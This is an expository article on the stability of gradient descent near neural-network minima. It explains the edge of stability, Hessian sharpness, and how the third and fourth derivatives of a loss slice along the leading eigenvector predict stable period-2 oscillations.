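# Testing the stability of neural network minima with slices of the loss along the leading Hessian eigenvector

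## Gradient descent, sharpness and the question the test answers

Slicing the loss along the leading Hessian eigenvector is a way to predict, from a few derivatives, how gradient descent will behave near a minimum of a neural network's loss. It addresses the common case where the minimum curves slightly too sharply for the step size. Under the standard theory, gradient descent cannot settle at such a minimum. It may still stay nearby, moving back and forth across it, depending on the shape of the loss a short distance from the bottom. The method is part of optimisation theory and draws on the study of dynamical systems. Interest in it grew after experiments in 2021 showed that neural networks routinely train at step sizes that the standard theory rules out.

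### Loss, curvature and slices

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with those parameters, for example the average squared gap between its outputs and the correct answers. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The simplest search method is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of first derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

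θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set, so the same starting point always leads to the same path. Practitioners almost always use small random batches instead, but the theory starts with the full-batch case because it has no randomness.

At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so the second derivatives describe the shape of the loss around it. The Hessian H is the matrix of these derivatives for all trainable parameters, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j. For any unit vector u, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only stretches, so that Hu = λu, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the sharpness,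 and the matching unit vector v is the leading eigenvector. No other direction has greater curvature. Older papers use "sharpness" for several other quantities, many of them connected with how well a network performs on new data. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, but in large networks many are zero because the parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss.

A slice reduces all this to a function of one variable. Starting from θ* and moving a signed distance t along v gives

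f(t) = L(θ* + t v)

with f'(0) = 0 and f''(0) = λ_max. Take the two-parameter loss L(x, y) = 10x² + ½y². Its Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1, the leading eigenvector lies along the x axis, and the slice is f(t) = 10t². Here the slice contains nothing beyond the sharpness. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and its slice also has third and fourth derivatives, which are the raw material of the test.

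### Where the step size becomes too large

On a quadratic in one variable, f(x) = ½λ(x − x*)² with λ > 0, the gradient is λ(x − x*). Putting this into the update gives

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηλ)(xₜ − x*)

so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive step size means η < 2/λ. Above 2/λ the factor is below −1. Each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side than it began.

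When λ = 10, the limit is η = 0.2. With η = 0.19 the factor is −0.9, so the iterates jump from one side of the minimum to the other, but after twenty steps their distance from it is about an eighth of what it was. With η = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows nearly sevenfold in twenty steps and continues to grow without limit. Increasing the step size by about a tenth therefore turns convergence into divergence. At exactly 0.2 the factor is −1, and gradient descent keeps alternating between two points at equal distances from the minimum, whatever its starting distance. The loss also stays constant, because each step multiplies the height above the minimum by (1 − ηλ)². Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that three things coincide at ηλ = 2 in this simplest case: the loss neither rises nor falls, each update exactly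 reverses the one before, and the multiplier has size one.

With many parameters and a quadratic loss, gradient descent follows the one-variable rule independently along each eigenvector, using that eigenvector's eigenvalue. For the loss with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a step size of 0.09 gives the factors −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. At 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. The second coordinate still approaches the minimum, but the first oscillates ever more widely, so the run diverges. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines the stability threshold for the step size, 2/λ_max. Equivalently, for a fixed step size η, the sharpness must satisfy λ_max < 2/η.

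### What networks do at the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness throughout full-batch training to test whether it stays below 2/η when training succeeds. Their main example was a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising apart from brief dips, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it rose to 2/η = 200.

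At first the network behaved as the quadratic calculation predicts. The parameters began to swing back and forth along the leading eigenvector, each swing wider than the last, until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. Gradient descent on a quadratic would have diverged from there, but the network's loss kept falling over long stretches, even as it rose and fell from one step to the next. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and in a Transformer trained on text. In another run, they trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped when it reached the new value of 2/η. This is good evidence that the step size had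 been limiting the sharpness.

In principle, one can choose a step size small enough to keep the sharpness under the ceiling. For a VGG image network, Cohen and colleagues followed the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6 along it. To keep the sharpness under the ceiling throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, far above that limit, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The tendency to sharpen is weaker in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training.

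Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) examine one such episode in detail in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a Vision Transformer, an image model, at η = 0.01, and its sharpness reached 200 at around step 2900. The swings along the leading eigenvector grew and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. Part of the stability came from the parameters moving to a region where the loss was less sharply curved.

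The finding holds well beyond small image networks, though not everywhere. Computing the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute, which is 2 divided by the smallest step along the current update that makes the loss rise. It reports progressive sharpening, by this measure, in published checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters, and describes the edge of stability as "prevalent but not universal". It disappeared when the step size became small enough, as it often does late in a run, and when the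 batches of data were small.

How far the sharpness rises also depends on the step size. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested step sizes from a ten-millionth to one and found that large steps could keep the sharpness below its starting value, in which case no progressive sharpening occurred. Chen and colleagues studied Muon, a newer optimiser that reshapes each gradient matrix before taking the step. They still found that a suitably redefined sharpness levelled off near its threshold, but successive updates were far from exactly reversing each other.

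The reason sharpness rises is less settled than the rise itself. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) gives a proof based on the total decrease in the loss. That total is finite, and each step's contribution to it depends on how far the curvature along the step lies below 2/η. If the squared lengths of the steps add up to infinity and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by squared length, must therefore approach 2/η. The proof relies heavily on the infinite sum, because a run that converges smoothly takes ever shorter steps whose squared lengths have a finite sum, and nothing then forces the curvature to 2/η. Two months later, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) still listed the mechanism behind progressive sharpening as unresolved.

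### Leave, or stay and oscillate?

If training holds the sharpness at or slightly above 2/η, the minima that gradient descent encounters will often be slightly too sharp for its step size. It cannot converge to such a minimum directly. It might drift away, or it might oscillate around the minimum at a steady distance until the step size falls, as it does towards the end of most training schedules, and then settle. Mulayoff and Stich (2026) argue in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* that the ability to sustain these oscillations determines which minima gradient descent can reach.

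On a real loss, the curvature changes with distance from the minimum, so swings that start to grow can keep growing or shrink again. The second derivatives at the minimum don't determine which happens, because they describe the loss there only as a quadratic. On a quadratic, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, at every distance, so the swings grow without limit at every minimum above the threshold.

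Mulayoff and Stich show this with a pair of functions, f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴ and f₋(x) = ½x² − ¼x⁴. Both have a minimum at zero with second derivative 1, so the stability threshold for the step size η is 2 for both. With η slightly above the threshold, at 2.1, one step of gradient descent on f₊ takes x to −x(1.1 + 2.1x²). The multiplier exceeds 1.1 in size everywhere except at zero and grows with distance, so the iterates move away from the minimum faster and faster. On f₋ the step takes x to −x(1.1 − 2.1x²), and near the minimum the multiplier shrinks with distance. A point at 0.1 moves out to about 0.108 on the other side, while a point at 0.3 moves in to about 0.273. At a distance of about 0.218 the multiplier has size 1, so gradient descent alternates between +0.218 and −0.218. This oscillation is stable because each step removes about a fifth of any small deviation from that distance. If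 the step size then drops to 1.9, every step shrinks the distance by at least a tenth, and the iterates converge to the minimum.

A period-2 orbit is a pair of points between which gradient descent alternates forever. It is stable if iterates that start near it converge to it. When η is exactly at the threshold, the quadratic has period-2 orbits at every distance from the minimum, but none is stable, and they disappear if η increases at all. On f₋, the orbit persists over a range of step sizes and widens as η increases.

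The two functions in this pair behave differently only because of their fourth derivatives. The third derivative, which measures how lopsided the valley is, is zero for both, but in general it matters too. Chen and Bruna (2023), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, found how the third and fourth derivatives combine for functions of one variable by looking for points to which gradient descent returns after two steps. A network's loss depends on many variables, but a slice of it along the leading eigenvector is a function of one variable, which connects it to the case they studied.

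The slice test takes the loss along the leading Hessian eigenvector through a minimum and computes the second, third and fourth derivatives of this one-variable function f at the minimum. If the stability quantity α = 3(f''')² − f'' f'''' is positive, the test predicts a stable period-2 orbit around the minimum for step sizes just above 2/λ_max.

The prediction concerns the dynamics of training and has no bearing on generalisation, the network's performance on data it has not seen. The two are easy to confuse because many researchers have long held that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sharpness, as they define it, is connected to generalisation. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence for a connection as mixed, with flatter solutions generalising better in some settings and worse in others. Gradient descent can remain near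 a minimum with positive α when the step size is slightly too large, but the network found there may generalise well or poorly.

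## Why slice along the leading eigenvector and not another direction

Any unit vector u gives a slice through a minimum. How sharply the slice bends at the bottom depends on how u lines up with the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Number the eigenvalues from the largest down, so that λ₁ = λ_max, and write cᵢ for the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. Then

uᵀHu = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + c_d²λ_d

where d is the number of parameters. The squares add up to 1 because u has length 1, so the curvature of a slice is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Choosing a direction means choosing the weights, and the leading eigenvector v puts all the weight on λ_max.

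### What a random direction averages away

A random direction is the easiest to produce, since it requires no derivatives. It favours no eigenvector, so each squared component has the same expected value, 1/d, and the expected curvature is

E[uᵀHu] = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d = trace(H)/d

The expected curvature along a random direction is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, divided by the number of parameters d. For a network with d = 1,000,000, a trace of 500 and λ_max = 100, that is 0.0005, which is 200,000 times smaller than the sharpness λ_max. A stability threshold estimated from such a slice would be a learning rate of 2/0.0005 = 4,000, but gradient descent becomes unstable above 2/100 = 0.02. On a quadratic, moving a distance of 1 along a random direction raises the loss by 0.00025 on average, compared with 50 along v.

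Drawing more random directions hardly helps. If no Hessian eigenvalue is negative, the curvature in this example varies between random directions with a standard deviation of at most about 0.0003. A thousand random slices would all look flat, even though a step size of 0.021 is too large at this minimum.

Some published plots use directions whose entries are independent standard Gaussians and do not rescale these directions to length 1. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the expected curvature is then the full trace of the Hessian, which would be 500 here. The slice looks steeper only because one unit on the horizontal axis corresponds to a distance of about 1,000 in parameter space. They also estimate the trace without any Hessian calculation, by fitting parabolas to many random slices and averaging the curvatures.

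The average falls so far below the maximum because trained networks usually have a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers, as Arjevani (2026) describes in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. For a ten-class problem, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers, ranging from 828.6 down to 20.5, and a median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134. The corresponding step-size thresholds are 0.0024 for the largest outlier, 0.098 for the smallest of the eight, and about 149 for a typical bulk direction.

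The split between outlier and bulk eigenvalues has several explanations. One attributes the outliers to the classes in the data, with roughly one outlier per class. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives a split from depth alone in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices successively. If each matrix stretches the directions it uses by about the same factor m, the dominant eigenvalues of the main part of the Hessian are close to L·m^(2(L−1)) and the bulk eigenvalues are close to m^(2(L−1)), a ratio of about L. Arjevani instead starts from a nearby, highly symmetric setting where many eigenvalues coincide, and obtains the eigenvalue clusters by breaking the symmetry.

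Averaging can also hide negative curvature. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Böttcher and Wheeler built a test function with 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions, and only about 0.5% of 10,000 random two-dimensional plots of it showed a saddle. Two trained image classifiers also looked like minima in random plots, although both had negative eigenvalues. The largest and smallest eigenvalues were 5007.9 and −16.4 for ResNet-56, and 1937.5 and −109.1 for DenseNet-121. In DenseNet-121, moving a distance of about 0.2 along the most negative direction cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten, although the loss on test images was large there.

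A slice along v would not have revealed these saddles either, because it passes through a steep valley in both networks. The slice test assumes that the network is at a minimum, so the smallest eigenvalue needs checking as well as the largest. This assumption can fail badly in large models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a small text collection and finds very large negative eigenvalues. The estimate uses ten iterations of the algorithm, and the paper describes it as only indicative because the model's training data are not public.

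### Why the instability begins along v

Close to a minimum, the quadratic rule applies, and each step multiplies the displacement along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλᵢ. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 80, a step size of 0.021 gives multipliers of −1.1 and −0.68, so the displacement grows along v and shrinks along the second eigenvector. Along a flat direction the multiplier is exactly 1, so the displacement does not change. For step sizes between 2/λ₁ and 2/λ₂, here 0.02 and 0.025, v is the only eigenvector whose multiplier exceeds 1 in absolute value. A small initial error therefore grows only along v, and the shape of the loss along v is the first influence on whether it keeps growing.

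The range of step sizes above 2/λ₁ but below 2/λ₂ can be narrow. Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and compared the step size with each eigenvector's threshold, 2/λᵢ. At the smallest step size, 0.0001, the ninth eigenvector always got at least 69% of the way to its threshold at some point in training, while the tenth never got beyond 25%. With two, three or five classes, the drop again came after the first k−1 eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. Networks trained on many classes may therefore have several directions close to instability at once, and a step size slightly above 2/λ₁ may also exceed 2/λ₂. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, there is no single leading eigenvector. Every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors has the same curvature,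 but the third and fourth derivatives can differ between directions.

Slices along the other top eigenvectors show what happens beyond the further stability thresholds of those directions. Below these thresholds, displacements along those eigenvectors die out in the quadratic approximation. On a real loss, they can still affect the oscillation along v through mixed derivatives, which involve two or more directions and so don't appear in a slice along any single eigenvector.

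A slice along the gradient shows directly whether the next step will lower the loss, and Kalra and colleagues' substitute for sharpness relies on the same idea, using the optimiser's update. But the gradient is zero at a minimum, so it gives no direction there. Close to a minimum, it leans towards the steep eigenvectors but doesn't line up exactly with any of them. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that most of the gradient lies in the span of the top few. If the cosine of the angle between the gradient and v is 0.3, v contributes 0.3² × 100 = 9 to the curvature of the slice in the example above. If the rest of the gradient lies in nearly flat directions, the threshold calculated from the slice would be 0.22, about eleven times too high. The gradient's direction also changes from step to step, so slicing along it gives no fixed function of one variable to differentiate.

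A slice along the leading eigenvector v can show why a run becomes unstable once the top directions are near their thresholds, but it leaves out the directions in which most of the steady decrease in the loss happens. In that phase, Lowell split the gradient into a part in the top nine directions and a part in the bulk, then took a trial step along each. For AlexNet, an older image network, at η = 0.001, the step along the top part raised the loss by 0.0064 on average, with large variation between measurements. The step along the bulk part lowered it by 0.0014, with much less variation.

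### All the parameters together

Finding the sharpest direction separately in each layer's parameters could save computation, but it can overestimate the largest stable step size. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained to turn 1 into 1 with the loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At the minimum w₁ = w₂ = 1, varying either weight alone gives a slice with curvature 1, which suggests a step size threshold of 2. But all four entries of the full Hessian are 1, so its leading eigenvector moves both weights equally, its largest eigenvalue is 2, and the true threshold is 1. With a step size of 1.5, gradient descent on either weight alone would multiply the error by −0.5 at each step and converge, but gradient descent on both weights multiplies a small error along the leading eigenvector by about −2 and moves away from the minimum.

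Gradient descent updates every layer in the same step, and the effects on the output add up. A direction within one layer is also a direction in the full parameter space, with zeros for the other layers, so no layer's largest eigenvalue can exceed λ_max. At a minimum, λ_max can be as large as the sum of the layers' largest eigenvalues. In a six-layer network, the largest eigenvalue of the sharpest layer could therefore be as small as one sixth of λ_max. This is why Chen and Bruna define curvature by the Hessian over all learnable parameters. A single layer's Hessian would be the right choice only if training held the other layers fixed.

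In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, Lowell and Kastner (2024) studied how layers combine in networks with six layers of 512 units. They split the dominant part of the Hessian into one contribution per layer and followed training with a solver that approximates infinitely small steps. They attribute the rise in sharpness to growing alignment between the layers' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in one layer affects the next. When the Jacobians align, a small change near the input can produce a large change in the output. The peak alignment grew with the size of the dataset. Arjevani finds similar clusters and outliers in layerwise Hessians, so it is hard to tell from a single layer's spectrum what that spectrum leaves out.

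### How slices came into use

The first widely used slices joined two points and did not use the Hessian. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, evaluated the loss at (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁ for a between 0 and 1. When θ₀ was the starting parameters and θ₁ the trained parameters, the loss usually fell smoothly along an almost convex curve, and they concluded that the tasks were "relatively easy to optimize". Between two separately trained networks, the loss rose to a barrier and fell again.

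Two solutions can lie in the same valley even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight network above, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, and so does every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 that joins them. The straight line between them passes through (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is about 0.16. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same effect in deep linear networks. A slice along the straight line also doesn't show the stability threshold at either end, because the line's direction has no particular relation to the leading eigenvector.

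The loss does not always decrease smoothly along the line from initialization to the trained solution. According to *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020), the loss on larger, more modern networks stays high until close to the trained solution. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identifies several training choices that systematically prevent the steady decrease.

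Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the loss along the interpolation line indicates how well training has gone, measured by accuracy on new images. They varied the data, starting point, optimiser and architecture, mostly for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Pre-training on a larger image collection removed barriers and improved accuracy. Leaving out batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, also removed barriers but lowered accuracy. A long plateau appeared both with stronger weight decay, which lowered accuracy, and with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, which raised it. Individual blocks of the network had barriers or smooth descents even when the whole network had a plateau. These results are a good reason not to judge training from an interpolation plot, but they don't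 count against the slice test, which isn't used to predict accuracy.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, found that the scale of the weights can also make these plots misleading. They trained the same image network with batches of 128 and of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay switched on, this reversed, although small batches gave better test accuracy in both cases. The weights had changed size, and a step of fixed length changes the network more when its weights are small. To correct for this, they proposed filter normalisation, which rescales each part of a random direction to the size of the matching filter, a group of weights that computes one feature. In the normalised plots, flatter minima had lower test error. They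 also warned that a plot along random directions that looks convex only shows that positive curvature dominates on average.

This normalisation would remove differences in sharpness that affect the stability of gradient descent. The two-weight network computes the same function at (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), but its sharpness is about 100 at the first point and 2 at the second, so the learning-rate threshold is 0.02 at the first and 1 at the second. Gradient descent updates the raw parameters, so the slice test needs a unit vector in those parameters.

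When Li and colleagues plotted training paths on random planes, the planes captured almost none of the movement. In a million dimensions, the expected cosine between two random directions is about 0.0008, so a random plane is nearly perpendicular to any given path. Two directions fitted to the path captured between 40% and 90% of its variation.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) introduced slices along sharp directions in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*. They marked the horizontal axis in units of the average training step along v, which shows how far one step reaches across the valley. They also moved the parameters along v alone, using the gradient's component in that direction and multiplying the usual step by factors from 0.25 to 4. In a small convolutional network, a quarter or half step lowered the loss by about 2% on average, while a double step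 raised it by 2.1% and a quadruple step by 11.1%. The loss switched from falling to rising at around the normal step length. On a quadratic with the exact gradient, that would put ηλ_max at about 2, three years before Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability. However, the gradients came from batches of 128, and their noise also raises the loss, so the true value may have been lower.

Böttcher and Wheeler proposed plotting the loss on the plane spanned by the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which made the saddles in their two classifiers' loss visible. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) treats the top two eigenvectors as a standard alternative to two random directions.

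Random slices remain common for language models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, used one fixed random direction throughout early training of 93- and 170-million-parameter models, and tracked the largest eigenvalues separately. After the first update, the eigenvalues fell steeply and the random slices widened. The two measures agreed in these runs, but only the eigenvalues bear directly on the stability threshold. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted benchmark scores instead of loss for models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores stayed the same over a wide basin along random directions, but collapsed at the smallest distance tested along the worst direction an optimiser could find. That direction need not be the leading eigenvector,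 but the result shows the same contrast between typical and worst directions.

In *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) measure how much the loss around a trained solution changes when the training set gains one example. They average the squared change over random Gaussian displacements within the span of the top D eigenvectors, instead of over all parameters. They tested this on a language model with 107 million parameters, using fewer than one in a million of the available dimensions and a loss that covered eight text sequences before the addition. The result nearly matched the average over the full space when each coordinate of the displacement had a standard deviation σ of 0.0001 or 0.001, but the two diverged at 0.01. A quadratic approximation of the loss was also accurate only up to about σ = 0.001. With D = 45, finding the eigenvectors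 took 17.5 seconds. After some further setup, a formula based on the quadratic approximation gave the answer about 18,000 times faster than direct sampling.

The close agreement is weaker evidence for the top eigenvectors than it first appears. Both averages include the squared change in the loss at the solution itself. This term is the same whatever directions one probes, and it dominates when the displacements are small enough. The displacements also differ greatly in length. At σ = 0.001, a typical one has length about 10 in the full space and about 0.007 in 45 dimensions. Kiselev and Grabovoy prove only for an idealised quadratic case that the top eigenvectors give the strongest signal. Their method measures how the loss responds to new data, and its quadratic formula omits the third and fourth derivatives that determine whether an oscillation along v is stable.

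## The condition on the derivatives of a slice

On a slice, gradient descent updates one number, the signed distance t from the minimum. The derivation below assumes that the iterates stay on the line, as they would if the loss had a single parameter. In many dimensions, the exact condition has further terms for the other eigenvectors.

Near the minimum, the slope of the slice is

f'(t) = f'' t + ½ f''' t² + ⅙ f'''' t³ + …

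where f'', f''' and f'''' stand for the derivatives at the minimum, t = 0. Just above the threshold each step jumps across the minimum, so a single step says little about whether the swings are growing. Two steps bring the iterate back to the side where it started. Chen and Bruna therefore compared the position after two steps, t₂, with the starting position, t₀.

### Two steps at the threshold

Set the step size to exactly η = 2/f''. One step then gives, up to third order,

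t₁ = −t₀ − b t₀² − c t₀³, with b = f'''/f'' and c = f''''/(3f'')

The second step applies the same rule to t₁. The first-order term changes sign twice, so it returns to t₀. The first step also adds −b t₀², which the second step changes to +b t₀². The second step adds −b t₁², which equals −b t₀² to second order. These two terms cancel, so the second-order term is zero for any value of f'''.

Two contributions survive at third order. Because t₁² is t₀² + 2b t₀³ rather than exactly t₀², the cancellation leaves −2b² t₀³ behind. The fourth derivative contributes c t₀³ twice, once from each step. Altogether

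t₂ = t₀ − 2(b² − c) t₀³ = t₀ − (2α / 3f''²) t₀³, with α = 3(f''')² − f'' f''''

plus terms of fourth order and higher. If α is positive, two steps bring the iterate closer to the minimum, and if α is negative, they take it further away. On a quadratic α is zero, which fits the earlier finding that gradient descent at the threshold repeats its swings at any distance. When α is zero on some other loss, derivatives beyond the fourth decide.

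### How wide the oscillation is

Now let the step size be slightly too large, with ηf'' = 2 + δ for a small positive δ. Each pair of steps multiplies a very small displacement by (1 + δ)², or about 1 + 2δ, which pushes the iterate outwards. The second-order term is no longer exactly zero, but it carries a factor δ and stays negligible. Adding the third-order term gives

t₂ ≈ (1 + 2δ) t₀ − (2α / 3f''²) t₀³

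With α positive, the outward push wins close to the minimum and the inward pull wins further out. They balance at a distance a where a² = 3f''²δ/α. Written in terms of the step size, this is

η ≈ 2/f'' + α a² / (3 f''³)

The orbit therefore has zero width at the threshold and widens as the square root of the excess step size. A small positive α means a wide orbit, because the inward pull grows slowly with distance. The two-step rule has derivative 1 − 4δ at distance a, so each pair of steps shrinks any small deviation by a fraction of about 4δ, and the iterates settle onto the orbit.

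A negative fourth derivative helps because the curvature then falls with distance from the minimum. A nonzero third derivative makes one side of the valley steeper and the other flatter, and this also helps, whichever side is steeper. On a period-2 orbit the two steps must undo each other, so the slopes at the two points are equal and opposite. Compared with a quadratic that has the same curvature at the minimum, reaching a given slope takes more distance on the flatter side and less on the steeper side, but the increase is larger than the decrease. The two points are therefore further apart than on the quadratic, so the orbit requires a step size above the threshold.

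Only the sign of α can be compared between slices without further work. Doubling the loss multiplies α by four, and halving the unit of distance divides it by 64, but neither change affects the behavior of gradient descent if the step size is adjusted to match.

### What has been proved

Chen and Bruna's Theorem 1 assumes that f''' is not zero and that α is positive. It takes a point x₀ close to the minimum x*, on the flatter side, and guarantees a step size at which two steps of gradient descent return exactly to x₀. If x₀ = x* − ε, that step size satisfies

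2/f'' < η < 2/(f'' − ε f''')

where ε has the same sign as f'''. The proof compares the two ends of this range. At the lower end, the calculation above applies, and two steps move the point towards the minimum. At the upper end they move it away, by an amount proportional to f'''ε². The outcome depends continuously on η, so at some step size in between the point does not move at all.

The theorem fails to cover symmetric valleys only because its upper limit depends on f''', and when f''' = 0 the upper and lower limits are equal. Chen and Bruna's Lemma 1 covers this case using the lowest-order nonzero derivative beyond the second, whose order k is at least 4. If k is even, an orbit exists when that derivative is negative. If k is odd, an orbit exists when the next derivative, of order k + 1, is negative. For k = 4, this condition agrees with the sign of α, which reduces to −f''f''''. For larger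 k, α is zero and doesn't determine whether an orbit exists, but the lemma still applies.

Their example is the sine function, which has a minimum at −π/2 with f''' = 0 and a negative fourth derivative. In an experiment on 2 sin(x), whose threshold is η = 1, gradient descent at η = 1.01 oscillated steadily. The width formula puts the orbit 0.245 from the minimum, and solving for the orbit directly gives 0.244.

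Both results are weaker than they may sound. Chen and Bruna define a "period-2 stable oscillation" as a point, other than a minimum, that returns to itself after two steps. The definition does not require nearby iterates to approach that point. The theorem also fixes the point first and then finds a step size to match, whereas in practice the step size is chosen before training.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved the convergence result needed for training. Suppose the loss has five continuous derivatives, and f'' and α are positive. Then for every step size in some range just above 2/f'', and every starting point close enough to the minimum except the minimum itself, the iterates converge to a period-2 orbit, with odd-numbered iterates approaching one point and even-numbered iterates the other. The result covers symmetric valleys without a separate case. Gan calls α product-stability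 because a positive value also lets gradient descent converge on losses that depend on the product of two parameters.

### The same test in dynamical systems

Mathematicians who study maps had a version of this test long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A map is a rule that takes each point to the next, and gradient descent on a slice is the map g(t) = t − ηf'(t). The minimum is a fixed point of this map, with slope g'(0) = 1 − ηf''. As η passes the threshold, the slope passes −1, which defines a period-doubling bifurcation, also called a flip bifurcation.

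There are two kinds. In a supercritical bifurcation, the fixed point becomes unstable and a stable period-2 orbit appears around it. In a subcritical one, an unstable period-2 orbit already surrounds the fixed point beforehand, and it shrinks onto the point and disappears. The lecture notes *Geometrical theory of dynamical systems* give the classical way to tell them apart, which uses the Schwarzian derivative of the map:

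Sg = g'''/g' − (3/2)(g''/g')²

The bifurcation is supercritical if Sg is negative at the fixed point and subcritical if it is positive. For gradient descent at the threshold, g' = −1, g'' = −2f'''/f'' and g''' = −2f''''/f''. Substituting these gives

Sg = 2f''''/f'' − 6(f''')²/f''² = −2α/f''²

A positive α and a negative Schwarzian derivative at the minimum are therefore the same condition.

Mulayoff and Stich start from a third form of the condition. At the threshold, a change of coordinates reduces any flip bifurcation to the map ξ → −ξ + C₀ξ³ plus smaller terms, where C₀ is the first Lyapunov coefficient. The new orbit is stable when C₀ is positive. In one variable, C₀ equals α/(3f''²). This form has the advantage of extending to many dimensions, and Gan also uses it in the later work on bifurcations.

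Stronger conclusions follow when the Schwarzian derivative is negative everywhere the map's slope is non-zero, not just at the minimum. *On the Use of the Schwarzian derivative in Real One-Dimensional Dynamics* (2024) gives the main result, Singer's theorem. For such a map on an interval, every attracting periodic orbit attracts either an endpoint of the interval or a critical point of the map, where its slope is zero. The proof uses the fact that applying the map repeatedly preserves the negative sign. Following the endpoints and the few critical points is therefore enough to find the attracting orbits, so there is no need to search the whole interval. A positive α at one minimum is far too little information to apply Singer's theorem.

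### Two quartics with opposite signs

The simplest check on the sign of α uses Mulayoff and Stich's pair of functions, f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴ and f₋(x) = ½x² − ¼x⁴. At x = 0, both have f'' = 1 and f''' = 0. The fourth derivative is 6 for f₊, which gives α = −6, and −6 for f₋, which gives α = 6.

On f₊, the iterates diverge for every starting point other than the minimum when η is above 2. Mulayoff and Stich prove this by showing that the distance to the minimum after each step is at least η − 1 times the previous distance and also at least η times the cube of the previous distance. The first bound implies that the iterate leaves the neighbourhood of the minimum, and the second implies that the distance then grows faster than exponentially. At η = 2.1, a distance of 0.1 grows to 1.4 in eleven steps and to more than 800 in the next two.

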